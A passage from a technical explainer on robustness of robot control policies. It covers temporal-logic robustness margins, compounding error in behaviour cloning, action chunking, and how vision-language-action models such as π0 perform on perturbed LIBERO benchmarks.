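If $W$ contains every pattern of up to five lost commands, route A passes and route B fails. If $W$ contains every pattern with one fall-causing slip, both routes fail, and the criterion does not distinguish 60% from 90%. The criterion implies a lower bound on the satisfaction probability when the designer knows how likely the actual disturbance is to lie in $W$. If that probability is at least 0.99, a policy that passes satisfies the specification with probability at least 0.99.

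Nobody can try every sequence in a continuous set one by one. The margin offers a shortcut. Suppose that each predicate function changes by at most $L$ per unit of state, so that $|\mu(s)-\mu(s')|\le L\,\|s-s'\|$, and that a disturbed run stays within $\delta$ of the undisturbed one at every time. Then the margin falls by at most $L\delta$. The proof goes through the rules in the table:

1. The margin of a predicate is $\mu(s_t)$, which changes by at most $L\delta$ by assumption.
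2. Negation reverses the sign and leaves the size of the change as it was.
3. If every number in a list changes by at most $L\delta$, then so do the smallest and the largest. No number can fall more than $L\delta$ below the old minimum, and the number that used to be smallest is now at most $L\delta$ above it. The same reasoning works for the maximum.
4. "And", "always", "eventually" and "until" only take minima and maxima, so the bound carries over from each part of a formula to the whole.

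If a run's margin exceeds $L\delta$, the specification therefore still holds under every disturbance that keeps the state within $\delta$ of that run. For the distance to the drop, $L=1$. If the courier moved continuously, it could stray by any distance under half a cell without falling.

The argument takes $\delta$ as given, which describes the deviation of the state rather than the error in the action. A policy that reacts to its own mistakes can turn small action errors into large state deviations, so a small bound on actuation noise does not guarantee a small $\delta$.

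### Margins in time

The argument also gives a loose bound when the robot is delayed. If the first command on route A is lost, the robot follows the same path one move late and is one cell away from where it would have been until it arrives. With $L=1$ and $\delta=1$, the bound guarantees only a margin of at least 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, but the robot arrives at move 11 with its margin still at 0.5.

A time margin measures such slack directly. The time margin of a run that satisfies the specification is the largest $k$ such that the run still satisfies it when the robot first waits in its initial state for $j$ steps, for every $j$ from 0 to $k$. Route A has a time margin of 5 moves and route B has one of 3. These are also the numbers of commands that each route can lose and still satisfy the specification.

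*Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas, 2022) allows shifts both forwards and backwards. It distinguishes synchronous shifts, where all parts of the system shift together, from asynchronous shifts, where each part may shift by a different amount, as when one of several vehicles runs late. In its example, two oscillating signals must stay within distance 1 of each other from time 145 to time 155. This requirement still holds if both signals shift together by up to 12 steps, but only up to 3 steps if they shift separately. Separate shifts also take more computation to check, because $n$ signals with shifts of up to $r$ steps can have $(2r+1)^n$ combinations, compared with $2r+1$ common shifts.

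Other definitions shift the times at which individual predicates are true. In the original version, all the shifts go in the same direction. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) extends this to let one predicate become true earlier while another becomes true later. But *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints* (2023) points out that a shift in a predicate does not always correspond to a shift in the robot's trajectory.

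A pause in the middle of a run delays only what comes after it, whereas a shift moves the whole run. The courier's specification depends only on the total time lost, so it makes no difference when the robot waits. The timing of the wait does matter for the requirement "reach A within 50 steps, then B at most 5 steps later", because a pause between A and B lengthens the gap between them, while a late start leaves it unchanged. Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas leave changes of speed out of their definition, but methods that account for pauses and speed changes exist for LTL.

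### "Always" over a long horizon

Noise with no upper limit, such as Gaussian noise, makes it hard to satisfy a specification that a condition must "always" hold. Suppose a policy steers a robot back to the exact centre of a corridor at every step, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ then pushes it sideways. If each wall is $3\sigma$ from the centre, the robot has a 0.27% chance of hitting a wall at each step. The probability that it avoids the walls is 0.76 over 100 steps and 0.07 over 1,000 steps. With walls at $5\sigma$, this probability falls to one half after about 1.2 million steps, or 34 hours at ten steps per second.

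In general, if the probability of leaving the safe set is at least $\epsilon>0$ at every step, whatever the policy does, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe for } T \text{ steps}) \le (1-\epsilon)^T \to 0 \quad\text{as } T\to\infty.$$

Such an $\epsilon$ exists whenever the safe set is bounded and every step adds fresh Gaussian noise of fixed size to the state. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) calls eventual failure "trivially" certain in this setting. Every policy then satisfies an unbounded "always" requirement with probability 0, so this probability cannot be used to compare policies. The usual remedy is to require safety for only a finite number of steps. For instance, *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) seeks a controller that keeps the system safe for $K$ steps with probability $1-\epsilon$.

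A system can have a positive probability of staying safe forever if its probability of failure at each step shrinks fast enough. For example, if that probability is 1% at the first step and halves at each step after that, the probability of ever failing is at most 2%. The risk can shrink in this way when the noise decreases as the state approaches its target. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) gives conditions under which the probability of any failure after time $T$ approaches zero as $T$ grows.

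### Training for probability or for margin

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compared satisfaction probability and expected margin as training objectives. A simulated robot moved between grid cells with a noisy heading. In the easier task, it had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then stay out of blue regions for a few steps. After 300 training runs, both policies satisfied the specification in all 500 test runs. The mean margin was 0.26 for the policy trained on margin and 0.23 for the one trained on probability.

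The harder task was to visit both a blue and a green region every 4 time units over a period of 12. After 1,200 training runs, the policy trained on margin satisfied the specification in every test run, and the policy trained on probability satisfied it in none. Jones and colleagues attribute the gap to partial credit. A run that almost completes the cycle gets a better margin than one that fails badly, so the margin gives the learner a measure of progress. If only success counts, both runs score zero, and the learner searches more or less at random until it succeeds. With unlimited training, the policy trained on probability would have reached a satisfaction probability at least as high as the other policy's. The experiment is therefore evidence that the margin is easier to learn from, not that it is a better definition of success.

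Jones and colleagues also offer a proof that, for "eventually" formulas, the policy with the highest expected margin is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. The main assumption is that states closer to the target region, or deeper inside it, have higher margins. The charging-pad example can meet this assumption and still contradict the conclusion, because the far pad has the higher expected margin but the lower probability of satisfaction. The proof varies the probability of success while holding fixed how deep successful runs go into the target region, but changing the policy can alter both.

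In their follow-up, Aksaray and colleagues found a smaller gap. On a similar task of repeated visits, training on margin gave a satisfaction probability of 0.936 and training on probability gave 0.732, after 2,000 training runs each. On a simple reaching task, the results were 1.000 and 0.999. However, to use a standard learning algorithm, they replaced both objectives with sums over time, which changes what the algorithm maximises. For "always" formulas, the substitute for probability adds a penalty of about 1 for each moment at which the inner formula fails, and almost nothing otherwise. It therefore minimises the expected number of failing moments, so ten failures in one run are penalised as much as one failure in each of ten runs. The substitute for margin adds a penalty of $e^{-50\rho}$ at each moment, which is 148 at a margin of −0.1 and 0.007 at +0.1, so it penalises bad moments far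 more heavily than an average would.

*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) brings time margins into this approach. Its two objectives are the probability that the time margin is at least some threshold and the expected value of the worst margin over all delays up to a limit. The threshold must be chosen carefully because it can change which route scores higher. On the walkway with 5% slips, route B meets a threshold of 3 moves with probability 0.90, against 0.60 for the other route. With a threshold of 4 moves, route B can never qualify, so the other route scores higher even though it falls in 40% of runs.

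Bozkurt and colleagues maximise satisfaction probability and give partial credit in another way, by treating each predicate as if the agent observed it through noise. A state near a threshold therefore earns part of the reward. In five simulated control tasks, their policies generally satisfied the specifications more often than policies rewarded according to the margin. The competing policies also had a different kind of memory, either a list of past observations or a recurrent network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. A closer test removes the noise from their own method, making each predicate either true or false. Satisfaction rates were about the same in most tasks without the noise, but the margins were typically smaller.

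## Why small errors grow when an imitated policy runs

If a cloned policy steers slightly too far left, it reaches a state to the left of the demonstrated ones, where it has less training data and may steer worse, which can take it even further from the demonstrations. When small action errors grow into large deviations this way, it is called compounding error.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical result about it. Suppose that a task lasts $T$ steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert $\pi^*$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

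$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Until the first disagreement, the learned policy visits the same states as the expert, so the rate $\epsilon$ applies. Over $T$ steps, the chance of a disagreement is at most $T\epsilon$. After a disagreement, the policy may be in states that the demonstrations do not cover, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. At most $T$ steps remain, so the expected added cost is at most $T \times T\epsilon$.

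For example, suppose a robot has a 0.001 probability of leaving its path on each move and never finds its way back. The expected number of moves off the path is 0.055 in a run of 10 moves and 4.9 in a run of 100, so a run ten times as long has about 89 times as many. If each mistake took the robot off the path for only one move, the expected numbers would be 0.01 and 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the extra cost grows quadratically in some problems. They also prove a bound of $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the growth is linear. But in this bound $\epsilon$ is the rate of disagreement in the states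 that the learned policy visits, and a fixed set of demonstrations is not enough to measure that rate.

For a temporal specification, the original argument gives a better result. A run can violate the specification only once, so the worst case after a disagreement costs 1 in total instead of 1 per step:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\tau\models\varphi) \ge \Pr\nolimits_{\pi^*}(\tau\models\varphi) - T\epsilon.$$

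With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the imitated policy's satisfaction probability is at most 10 percentage points below the expert's if the dynamics are the same as in the demonstrations.

All of these bounds use the 0-1 loss, which counts any difference between two actions as a full error, however small. This suits the courier, which has five actions to choose from, but if an expert steers at 3 degrees and the network steers at 3.001, the network is counted as wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner sees $n$ exact samples of an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, with slope at most 1. The learner can get within about $1/n$ of the function, yet its expected 0-1 loss is still 1. The quadratic bound then allows an extra cost of $T^2$, although no run can cost more than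 $T$. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible, but the rounding errors can compound too.

### Deviations that shrink or grow

With continuous actions, the size of a deviation matters, and so does what happens to it from one step to the next. Suppose a car starts exactly on the demonstrated path, 0.5 m from the edge of the road, and imperfect steering pushes it 0.01 m towards the edge at every step. If each step also multiplies the existing deviation by $k$, then

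$$e(t+1) = k\,e(t) + 0.01, \quad e(0)=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e(t) = 0.01\,\frac{k^t-1}{k-1} \quad\text{for } k \ne 1.$$

| $k$ | Deviation at step 10 (m) | At step 19 (m) | At step 50 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 11.6 |

At $k=0.9$ the deviation never exceeds 0.1 m, because each step removes a tenth of the existing deviation, and at 0.1 m that equals the new error added. At $k=1.1$ the car passes the edge at step 19.

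The robustness margin turns this growth into a time of violation. As before, a run with margin $\rho$ tolerates any deviation below $\rho/L$, where $L$ limits how fast the predicate functions change. With an error of $c$ per step and $k>1$, the deviation first reaches that limit at step

$$t^* = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\!\big(1 + (k-1)\,\rho/(cL)\big)}{\ln k} \right\rceil.$$

For the car, this is $\ln 6/\ln 1.1 = 18.8$, rounded up to 19. The car therefore meets a requirement to stay on the road for 18 steps, but not for 19. In general, a run may continue successfully beyond $t^*$ because a deviation can point in a harmless direction.

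Better training lowers $c$, but the time until the violation grows only logarithmically as $c$ shrinks. Halving the error to 0.005 m delays the violation from step 19 to step 26, and cutting the original error tenfold to 0.001 m delays it to step 42. At $k=0.9$, however, the car stays on the road indefinitely as long as $c$ is below 0.05 m.

### Stability of the dynamics and of the closed loop

The factor $k$ has two parts. Suppose the car's deviation $x_t$ follows $x_{t+1} = \alpha x_t + u_t$, and the policy responds with the command $u_t = \kappa x_t$. Then $k = \alpha + \kappa$. Here $\alpha$ describes the open loop, in which the commands do not react to the deviation, and the sum describes the closed loop, in which the policy observes the deviation and responds.

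With $\alpha = 1.1$, the dynamics are unstable, but an expert with $\kappa = -0.2$ brings the factor down to 0.9. Dynamics with $\alpha = 0.9$ are stable on their own, but a policy with $\kappa = +0.2$ makes the closed loop unstable. If the expert never leaves the path, every recorded pair is $x = 0$, $u = 0$, and both values of $\kappa$ fit the data perfectly.

Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of stability for systems with many dimensions. Take two runs with different starting states and different commands. The dynamics are exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable if there are constants $C\ge 1$ and $0<r<1$ such that

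$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C r^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{j=1}^{t} C r^{t-j}\,\|u_j-u'_j\|.$$

The effect of a different starting state, and of each different command, shrinks by a constant factor per step. If two runs start in the same state and their commands differ by at most $c$ at each step, their states never differ by more than $Cc/(1-r)$. With $C=1$, $r=0.9$ and $c=0.01$, this bound is 0.1, as in the scalar example. The same definition applies to a closed loop, where $u$ and $u'$ are inputs added to the policy's own commands.

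Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the learned policy's closed loop is stable in this sense, the extra cost of running the policy is at most a constant times its action error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The constant is $\frac{C}{1-r}(2+L_\pi)$, where $L_\pi$ bounds how steeply the policy's action changes with the state. The hard part is getting a stable closed loop from demonstrations alone.

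### A lower bound for smooth policies

Their main theorem concerns problems that look harmless, with these premises:

- The expert is deterministic, and its action changes smoothly with the state.
- The dynamics are deterministic, smooth and exponentially stable, both on their own and in closed loop with the expert. The learner does not know them.
- The learned policy depends only on the current state, and its average action is smooth. It may add random noise, but the noise distribution must be the same in every state. An ordinary neural network trained on squared error can fit this description, as can a Gaussian policy with fixed variance.
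- The learner receives $n$ demonstrations and cannot try actions or ask the expert anything afterwards.

Let $\epsilon_n$ be an action error that some algorithm can achieve, up to a constant, on the expert's states. It shrinks as a power of $n$, so the supervised learning problem is manageable. The theorem constructs a family of problems in which, for every algorithm that returns such a smooth policy, at least one problem has an expected extra cost of at least

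$$c_0\,\min\big\{1.05^{\,T}\,\epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\big\}.$$

Here $c_0$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit the policy's slope and curvature. The factor $1.05^T$ doubles about every 14 steps and is about 131 at 100 steps. If the training error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, the learner needs about 131 times as many demonstrations to cancel that factor at 100 steps. The second term keeps the bound from growing without limit.

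The bound also applies to inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded data, because it restricts the policy and not the algorithm that produces it. A companion theorem shows that the probability of large costs does not shrink as $n$ grows, so the average cost does not come only from increasingly rare, extreme failures.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

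The core of the proof is a pair of systems with two state variables, $y$ and $z$, and two commands, $u$ and $v$. With one choice of the free parameter in the construction, they are:

$$\text{System 1:}\quad y' = 1.25\,y + 0.375\,z + u, \qquad z' = -0.375\,y + 0.5\,z + v$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad y' = -0.9375\,y + 0.375\,z + u, \qquad z' = 0.5\,z + v$$

Both systems are stable if the commands are zero. System 1 is stable even though $y$ is multiplied by 1.25 at each step, because a positive $y$ pushes $z$ down, and a negative $z$ then pulls $y$ back.

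Near the origin, all demonstrations start with $y=0$. Each system has its own expert, and on these states both experts command $u=-0.375z$ and $v=0$. The command cancels the effect of $z$ on $y$, so $y$ stays at zero and $z$ halves at every step. The recordings from the two systems are identical.

A smooth policy is almost linear close to the origin. If it matches the recordings, it has the form $u = a\,y - 0.375\,z$ and $v = b\,y$, where the data do not determine $a$ or $b$. By copying $-0.375z$, the policy has removed the link that kept $y$ in check in system 1. What remains is

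$$y' = (1.25+a)\,y \;\text{ in system 1}, \qquad y' = (-0.9375+a)\,y \;\text{ in system 2}.$$

For the deviation $y$ to shrink, $a$ must be below −0.25 in system 1 and above −0.0625 in system 2, and no value satisfies both. The best compromise, $a\approx-0.156$, makes $y$ grow by about 9% per step in either system. Each expert knows its own system and brings $y$ to zero in one step, but the same reaction in the other system would more than double $y$ every step.

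A policy that always commands zero would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert, because its action error is large wherever $z$ is not zero.

The initial error arises in a separate region, where the other demonstrations start and the expert must cancel a nonlinear function exactly to land on the origin. A learner with finitely many demonstrations can only approximate this function, so it misses the origin by about $\epsilon_n$ in the $y$ direction. The closed loop then multiplies this error at every step.

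### Changing the premises

A learner could choose a suitable $a$ if the system it was controlling were known. A policy with memory could identify the system from how $y$ responds. Even without identifying the system, a policy can hedge if it does not have to be smooth, memoryless and uniform in its noise.

Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a scalar system whose sign is unknown, $x_{t+1} = \pm 1.1\,x_t + u_t$. A policy that alternates between the commands $-1.1x$ and $+1.1x$ brings the state to zero within two steps, though it first multiplies the state by 2.2 if it starts with the wrong sign. Picking one of the two commands at random also works in most runs. Starting from a deviation of 0.01, the policy exceeds a margin of 0.5 only if it guesses wrong five times in a row, which has a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. Yet the expected deviation after 50 guesses is $0.01 \times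 1.1^{50} \approx 1.2$, because the deviation becomes enormous in a few runs. The average deviation therefore compounds exponentially even though the satisfaction probability is about 97%.

If the dynamics may be unstable, no policy class avoids rapid error growth in the worst case. The corresponding theorem shows that even policies with memory and arbitrary randomness can incur an extra cost of at least a constant times $\min\{2^T\epsilon_n, 1\}$, although the expert stabilises the system. The theorem requires $T \le \tfrac12 e^{d/8}$, where $d$ is the number of state variables, so it covers a 100-step task only if there are at least 43 variables. An arm with seven joints has 14, counting positions and velocities, so the theorem as stated does not cover long tasks for the arm alone.

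The most practical way to avoid this growth is to train on more varied data. In the pair of systems, a single demonstration starting at $y=0.1$, $z=0$ would distinguish the two experts, since one responds with $u=-0.125$ and the other with $u\approx+0.094$. More generally, Simchowitz and colleagues show that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states follow a probability density that changes gradually and surrounds the usual path in all directions. For a smooth expert and learner and a small enough training error, the execution error is then at most proportional to the training error times $T$, plus a term for thinly covered states. This holds even if the dynamics are unstable on their own, as long as the expert stabilises them. Injecting noise while the expert demonstrates is one way to collect such data.

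Simulations on a four-dimensional version of the stable construction match the theory. All methods learned from 8,192 demonstrations and ran for up to 32 steps. Behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss accumulated large errors, and it performed worse in operation as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, did better, and better still when it executed chunks of 4 or 8 actions without observing the state in between. Chunking avoided the exponential growth in error because the policy cannot react wrongly within a chunk, while the stable dynamics shrink the deviation.

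Random commands and zero commands both started with larger errors than the learned policies but ended with smaller ones. This result shows how harmful a wrong reaction can be, but it also shows how unusual the construction is, since doing nothing fails in most real tasks.

### How far the bound applies to robots

Most current robot policies do not satisfy the third premise. Nearly every recent large-scale effort to train robot policies has used chunks, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). A chunked policy depends on an earlier state as well as the current one, so the $1.05^T$ bound does not apply to it.

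How fast errors grow also depends on the type of command the policy sends. Lazzati and colleagues prove a worst-case bound that grows as $2^T$ for policies that choose one action at a time. Suppose the next state changes by at most as much as the state and the action together, and the policy's action changes by at most as much as the state. A deviation $e$ then contributes up to $e$ directly and up to $e$ through the policy's reaction, so it can double at each step. Many robot arms, however, receive a target position and move there almost regardless of where they were. The direct contribution then disappears, and the deviation can grow only by the policy's new error at each step. The total deviation over the run therefore grows roughly as $T^2$. For a task of 20 steps, $2^T$ is about a million and $T^2$ is 400.

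Success rates in simulation also fall short of exponential collapse. Lazzati and colleagues trained diffusion policies on human demonstrations and compared single actions with the best chunk length:

| Simulated tasks | Single actions | Chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% |
| Moving a can | 83.7% | 97.2% |
| Hanging up a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% |

The losses are large for precise work, but a policy that reacts at every step still moves the can five times out of six. Compounding errors cause only part of the gap. Human demonstrators also pause, for instance after gripping a drawer handle, and a policy without memory cannot reproduce a pause of a fixed length.

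*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) directly tested the premise of stable dynamics in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At many states, Goyal added to one action a small error that matched a trained policy's typical error in size, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and fitted a growth rate to the resulting deviation. Over 24 steps, the deviation clearly shrank by at least half when starting from no more than 5.5% of the states in any task. It clearly grew to at least double its size when starting from between 3% and 31% of the states, depending on the task. The remaining states showed no clear change of that size.

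In 40% to 85% of the states, the deviation at least doubled within the first 8 steps. It typically rose fast and then levelled off. These robots therefore match neither the exponentially stable systems of the main theorem nor a system in which errors multiply without end. The failure of the stability premise is not reassuring, because chunks are supposed to help through that same stability. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) guarantees limited compounding for long enough chunks only if the dynamics are stable. An error that persists without growing corresponds to $k=1$, where repeated errors still add up. Goyal injected only one error per test, so his measurements do not show how fast they add up.

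### Policy error and actuator disturbance

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* lists several reasons why a cloned policy leaves the expert's path. Some belong to the policy, such as a network with too little capacity or too few demonstrations. Others, such as latency and inaccurate control signals, would affect the expert as well. In the scalar example, they enter as separate terms:

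$$e(t+1) = k\,e(t) + c + w_t,$$

where $c$ is the policy's error on the demonstrated path and $w_t$ is the disturbance from the actuators. Both accumulate through the same factor $k$, which includes the policy's reaction to deviations. The next table gives the deviation at step 50 for the dynamics with $\alpha=1.1$.

| Policy | Exact motors (m) | Motors add 0.01 m per step (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: $k=0.9$, $c=0$ | 0 | 0.1 |
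| Clone with the right reaction: $k=0.9$, $c=0.01$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Clone with no reaction: $k=1.1$, $c=0$ | 0 | 11.6 |
| Clone with no reaction: $k=1.1$, $c=0.01$ | 11.6 | 23.3 |

The third policy has zero training error and follows the path perfectly when the motors are exact, so no test under those conditions can distinguish it from the expert. With the disturbance, it leaves the road at step 19. More demonstrations of undisturbed driving would not fix this, because they contain no deviations for the expert to correct.

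Random disturbances cause the same problem more slowly. If the motors add independent noise with standard deviation 0.01 m instead of a constant push, the third policy's deviation at step 50 has a standard deviation of about 2.6 m, compared with 0.02 m for the expert.

To measure the policy's reaction separately, Goyal repeated his test and let the policy choose a new action at every step after the injected error. He compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed run of the same policy, using the same random numbers in both. If the policies had learned to recover, many deviations that grew under replay should have shrunk. Replanning often stopped the clear growth, but almost none of these deviations shrank. The diffusion policies in this test had learned from expert demonstrations without added disturbances, so they had seen few recoveries.

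Some actuator faults change $k$ instead of adding to the error. If the motors deliver only a fraction $\lambda$ of each command, the expert's factor becomes $1.1 - 0.2\lambda$, which exceeds 1 when $\lambda$ is below one half. The expert is then unstable, and so is a policy that copies it perfectly in every state.

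## How much success current robot policies lose under perturbation

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, for example putting a bowl on a plate. The best vision-language-action models now succeed in about 97% of runs without perturbations, so researchers have started to add them. Many of these tests do not perturb actions or dynamics. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the camera, lighting, background, image noise, instruction, object layout and starting pose of the arm. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 perturbations, all of images or text. Two benchmarks, one by Guo and colleagues and the other *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), also perturb the action after the policy has chosen it.

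### Noise, bias and pushes

Guo and colleagues test 17 perturbations, of which five affect actions, six camera images, three the environment and three instructions. π0, the model they mainly study, succeeds in 96.0% of unperturbed runs. Its success rate averages 44.5% under the action perturbations, 62.6% under the image ones, 74.8% under the environment ones and 80.9% under the instruction ones. The next table lists the perturbations applied after the policy chooses an action, with their sizes on a scale where commands run from −1 to 1. The last column gives the results of their training method, RobustVLA.

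| Perturbation | Size | π0 (%) | RobustVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Uniform noise | up to ±0.04 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation 0.3 | 31.4 | 36.0 |
| Constant bias | 0.03 | 23.0 | 42.3 |
| Jump to an extreme value | 5% chance | 52.7 | 58.7 |
| Spike of size 1 | 5% chance | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| External push | 200 newtons | 37.1 | 40.8 |

The constant bias does more damage than Gaussian noise ten times its size, plausibly because errors in a constant direction never cancel out. The average for the environment group understates the harm from the external push, because the other two perturbations in the group, irrelevant objects and changed lighting, leave π0's success rate above 93%.

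In a separate test, Guo and colleagues increased the noise gradually. Action noise of 0.05 cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and at 0.1 the model failed completely. They conclude that actions are the most fragile modality and attribute this to compounding error. These thresholds cannot hold for every kind of action noise, since π0 still succeeds in 31.4% of runs with Gaussian noise of 0.3. The comparison between modalities also depends on how the noise is scaled. Guo and colleagues express it as a percentage of the largest value each modality allows, but noise of 5% can make a gripper miss a bowl when it affects every movement and is hard to see when it affects a pixel's brightness.

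### Training against the most harmful noise

π0 generates a chunk of actions by starting from random numbers and moving them towards a plausible set of commands. The network learns the velocity of this movement, and the training loss $\mathcal{L}_\theta(o,A)$ is the squared error of that velocity for observation $o$ and demonstrated actions $A$. RobustVLA adds a second term:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\mathcal{L}_\theta(o,A) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.03} \mathcal{L}_\theta(o, A+\delta)\Big], \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

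For each training example, the algorithm searches for the change $\delta$, limited to 0.03 in each command, that increases the loss most. It takes three steps of size 0.01 in the direction that increases the loss. The network then trains on both the original and the changed actions. The method also alters images and instructions and trains the network to produce the same actions. At each training step, it favours the alterations that have recently raised the loss most, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

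Across all 17 perturbations, RobustVLA raises the average success rate from 62.6% to 76.6%. Most of the gain comes from image perturbations, where the average rises from 62.6% to 90.0%. Under action perturbations, the average rises only from 44.5% to 53.3%, and doubling the limit on $\delta$ to 0.06 leaves it at 53.2%.

The gain is probably smaller because the added noise changes the action the network learns to output, but not the states in the data. The data don't include the states that a wrong action would have led to, so the policy cannot learn to recover from them.

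Fei and colleagues also found that changing the arm's starting pose, which puts it in unfamiliar states much as an actuator fault would, cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 6.6%. They then fine-tuned another model, OpenVLA-OFT, on more than 20,000 runs with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose.

Guo and colleagues also tested four tasks on a real arm, with 25 demonstrations per task. They perturbed the images, surroundings and instructions, disturbed the motor calibration, and interfered with the serial connection. Every method succeeded in all unperturbed runs. Under perturbation, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's, a much larger gain than in simulation. This figure pools all four groups of perturbations, so it does not show how much the method helps against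 actuator faults. More data narrowed the gap. On one task, going from 25 to 100 demonstrations raised π0 from 37.5% to 65.0% and RobustVLA from 92.5% to 95.0%. The real-robot tests left out external pushes, which could have damaged the arm.

### Delay, dropped commands and changed objects

Chen and colleagues tested seven models with 22 perturbations at three strengths each, for a total of 93,800 runs including the unperturbed ones. Success rates were 79% to 97% without perturbation and 40% to 63% with it. To compare models, they divided each model's success rate with perturbation by its rate without. On average, this ratio was 48% under delay, 70% when some commands were dropped and replaced with zero, and 70% when the friction and mass of objects changed.

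The results at each strength give a different picture. These are for π0.5, a successor to π0, which succeeded in 97.0% of clean runs:

| Perturbation | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1 step: 72.5% | 3 steps: 63.5% | 5 steps: 35.0% |
| Dropped commands | 5%: 73.5% | 10%: 76.5% | 20%: 72.5% |
| Gaussian action noise | 0.01: 73.0% | 0.05: 73.5% | 0.1: 68.5% |
| Object friction and mass | up to 1.25×: 66.5% | up to 1.5×: 70.5% | up to 2×: 71.0% |

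Every mild setting lowers success by more than 20 points. So does saving the camera images as JPEG files at quality 90, which people can hardly notice. Success rises from 75.5% with one irrelevant object on the table to 93.0% with five. Chen and colleagues do not explain the initial drop, but something other than the strength of the perturbation appears to cause much of it.

The change from mild to strong perturbation is therefore more informative than the comparison with clean runs. For π0.5, dropping four times as many commands or widening the range of friction and mass makes almost no difference, so the 70% figures may overstate the harm from these two perturbations. Delay is clearly harmful, because all seven models get worse as it increases, and at five steps they keep only 16% to 45% of their clean success.

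The effect was even larger in a pilot test for *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of faults in a robot's hardware setup, where a delay of eight steps (400 milliseconds) cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. The final benchmark leaves delay out, on the grounds that an engineer can compensate for it without changing the model. As evidence, *LIBERO-RIG* reports that a replay with compensation solved every delayed condition. This shows that the tasks remain feasible, but a replay has all its commands in advance, so the system can send each one early. A policy that reacts to what it sees has to predict what it will need to do when the command takes effect. The 1% is the relevant figure for someone deploying the model without compensation.

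### Why the benchmarks rank vision and action differently

In *LIBERO-MOR*, the models kept on average 60.8% of their success under action perturbations and 55.4% under visual ones, so vision looks more fragile. Guo and colleagues found the reverse. Much of the disagreement comes from what each benchmark includes and how strong it is:

| | Guo and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Action perturbations | Uniform and Gaussian noise, bias, jumps, spikes | Gaussian noise, delay, dropped commands |
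| Strongest Gaussian action noise | 0.3 (π0 succeeds in 31.4%) | 0.1 (π0.5 succeeds in 68.5%) |
| Visual perturbations | Six, without occlusion | Ten, with up to 40% of the image covered |
| Strongest motion blur | 5 pixels (π0 succeeds in 93.7%) | 15 pixels (π0.5 succeeds in 0.5%) |

*LIBERO-MOR* omits constant bias, which was the action perturbation that hurt π0 most. It adds occlusion, the most harmful of its 22 perturbations. It also averages results over three perturbation strengths, whereas Guo and colleagues use one strength for each perturbation in their main results.

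The gap between visual and action perturbations also depends on which models are tested. UniVLA, one of the seven, keeps only 39.5% of its success under visual perturbations, and excluding it narrows the gap by about a third. Two others, GR00T-N1.7 and CogACT, do slightly worse under action perturbations than under visual ones. In the other benchmark, dead pixels, a visual perturbation, harmed π0 most, leaving it at 20.8%. Neither ranking therefore describes a general property of robot policies, and an engineer who expects a particular fault should look up the result for that fault.

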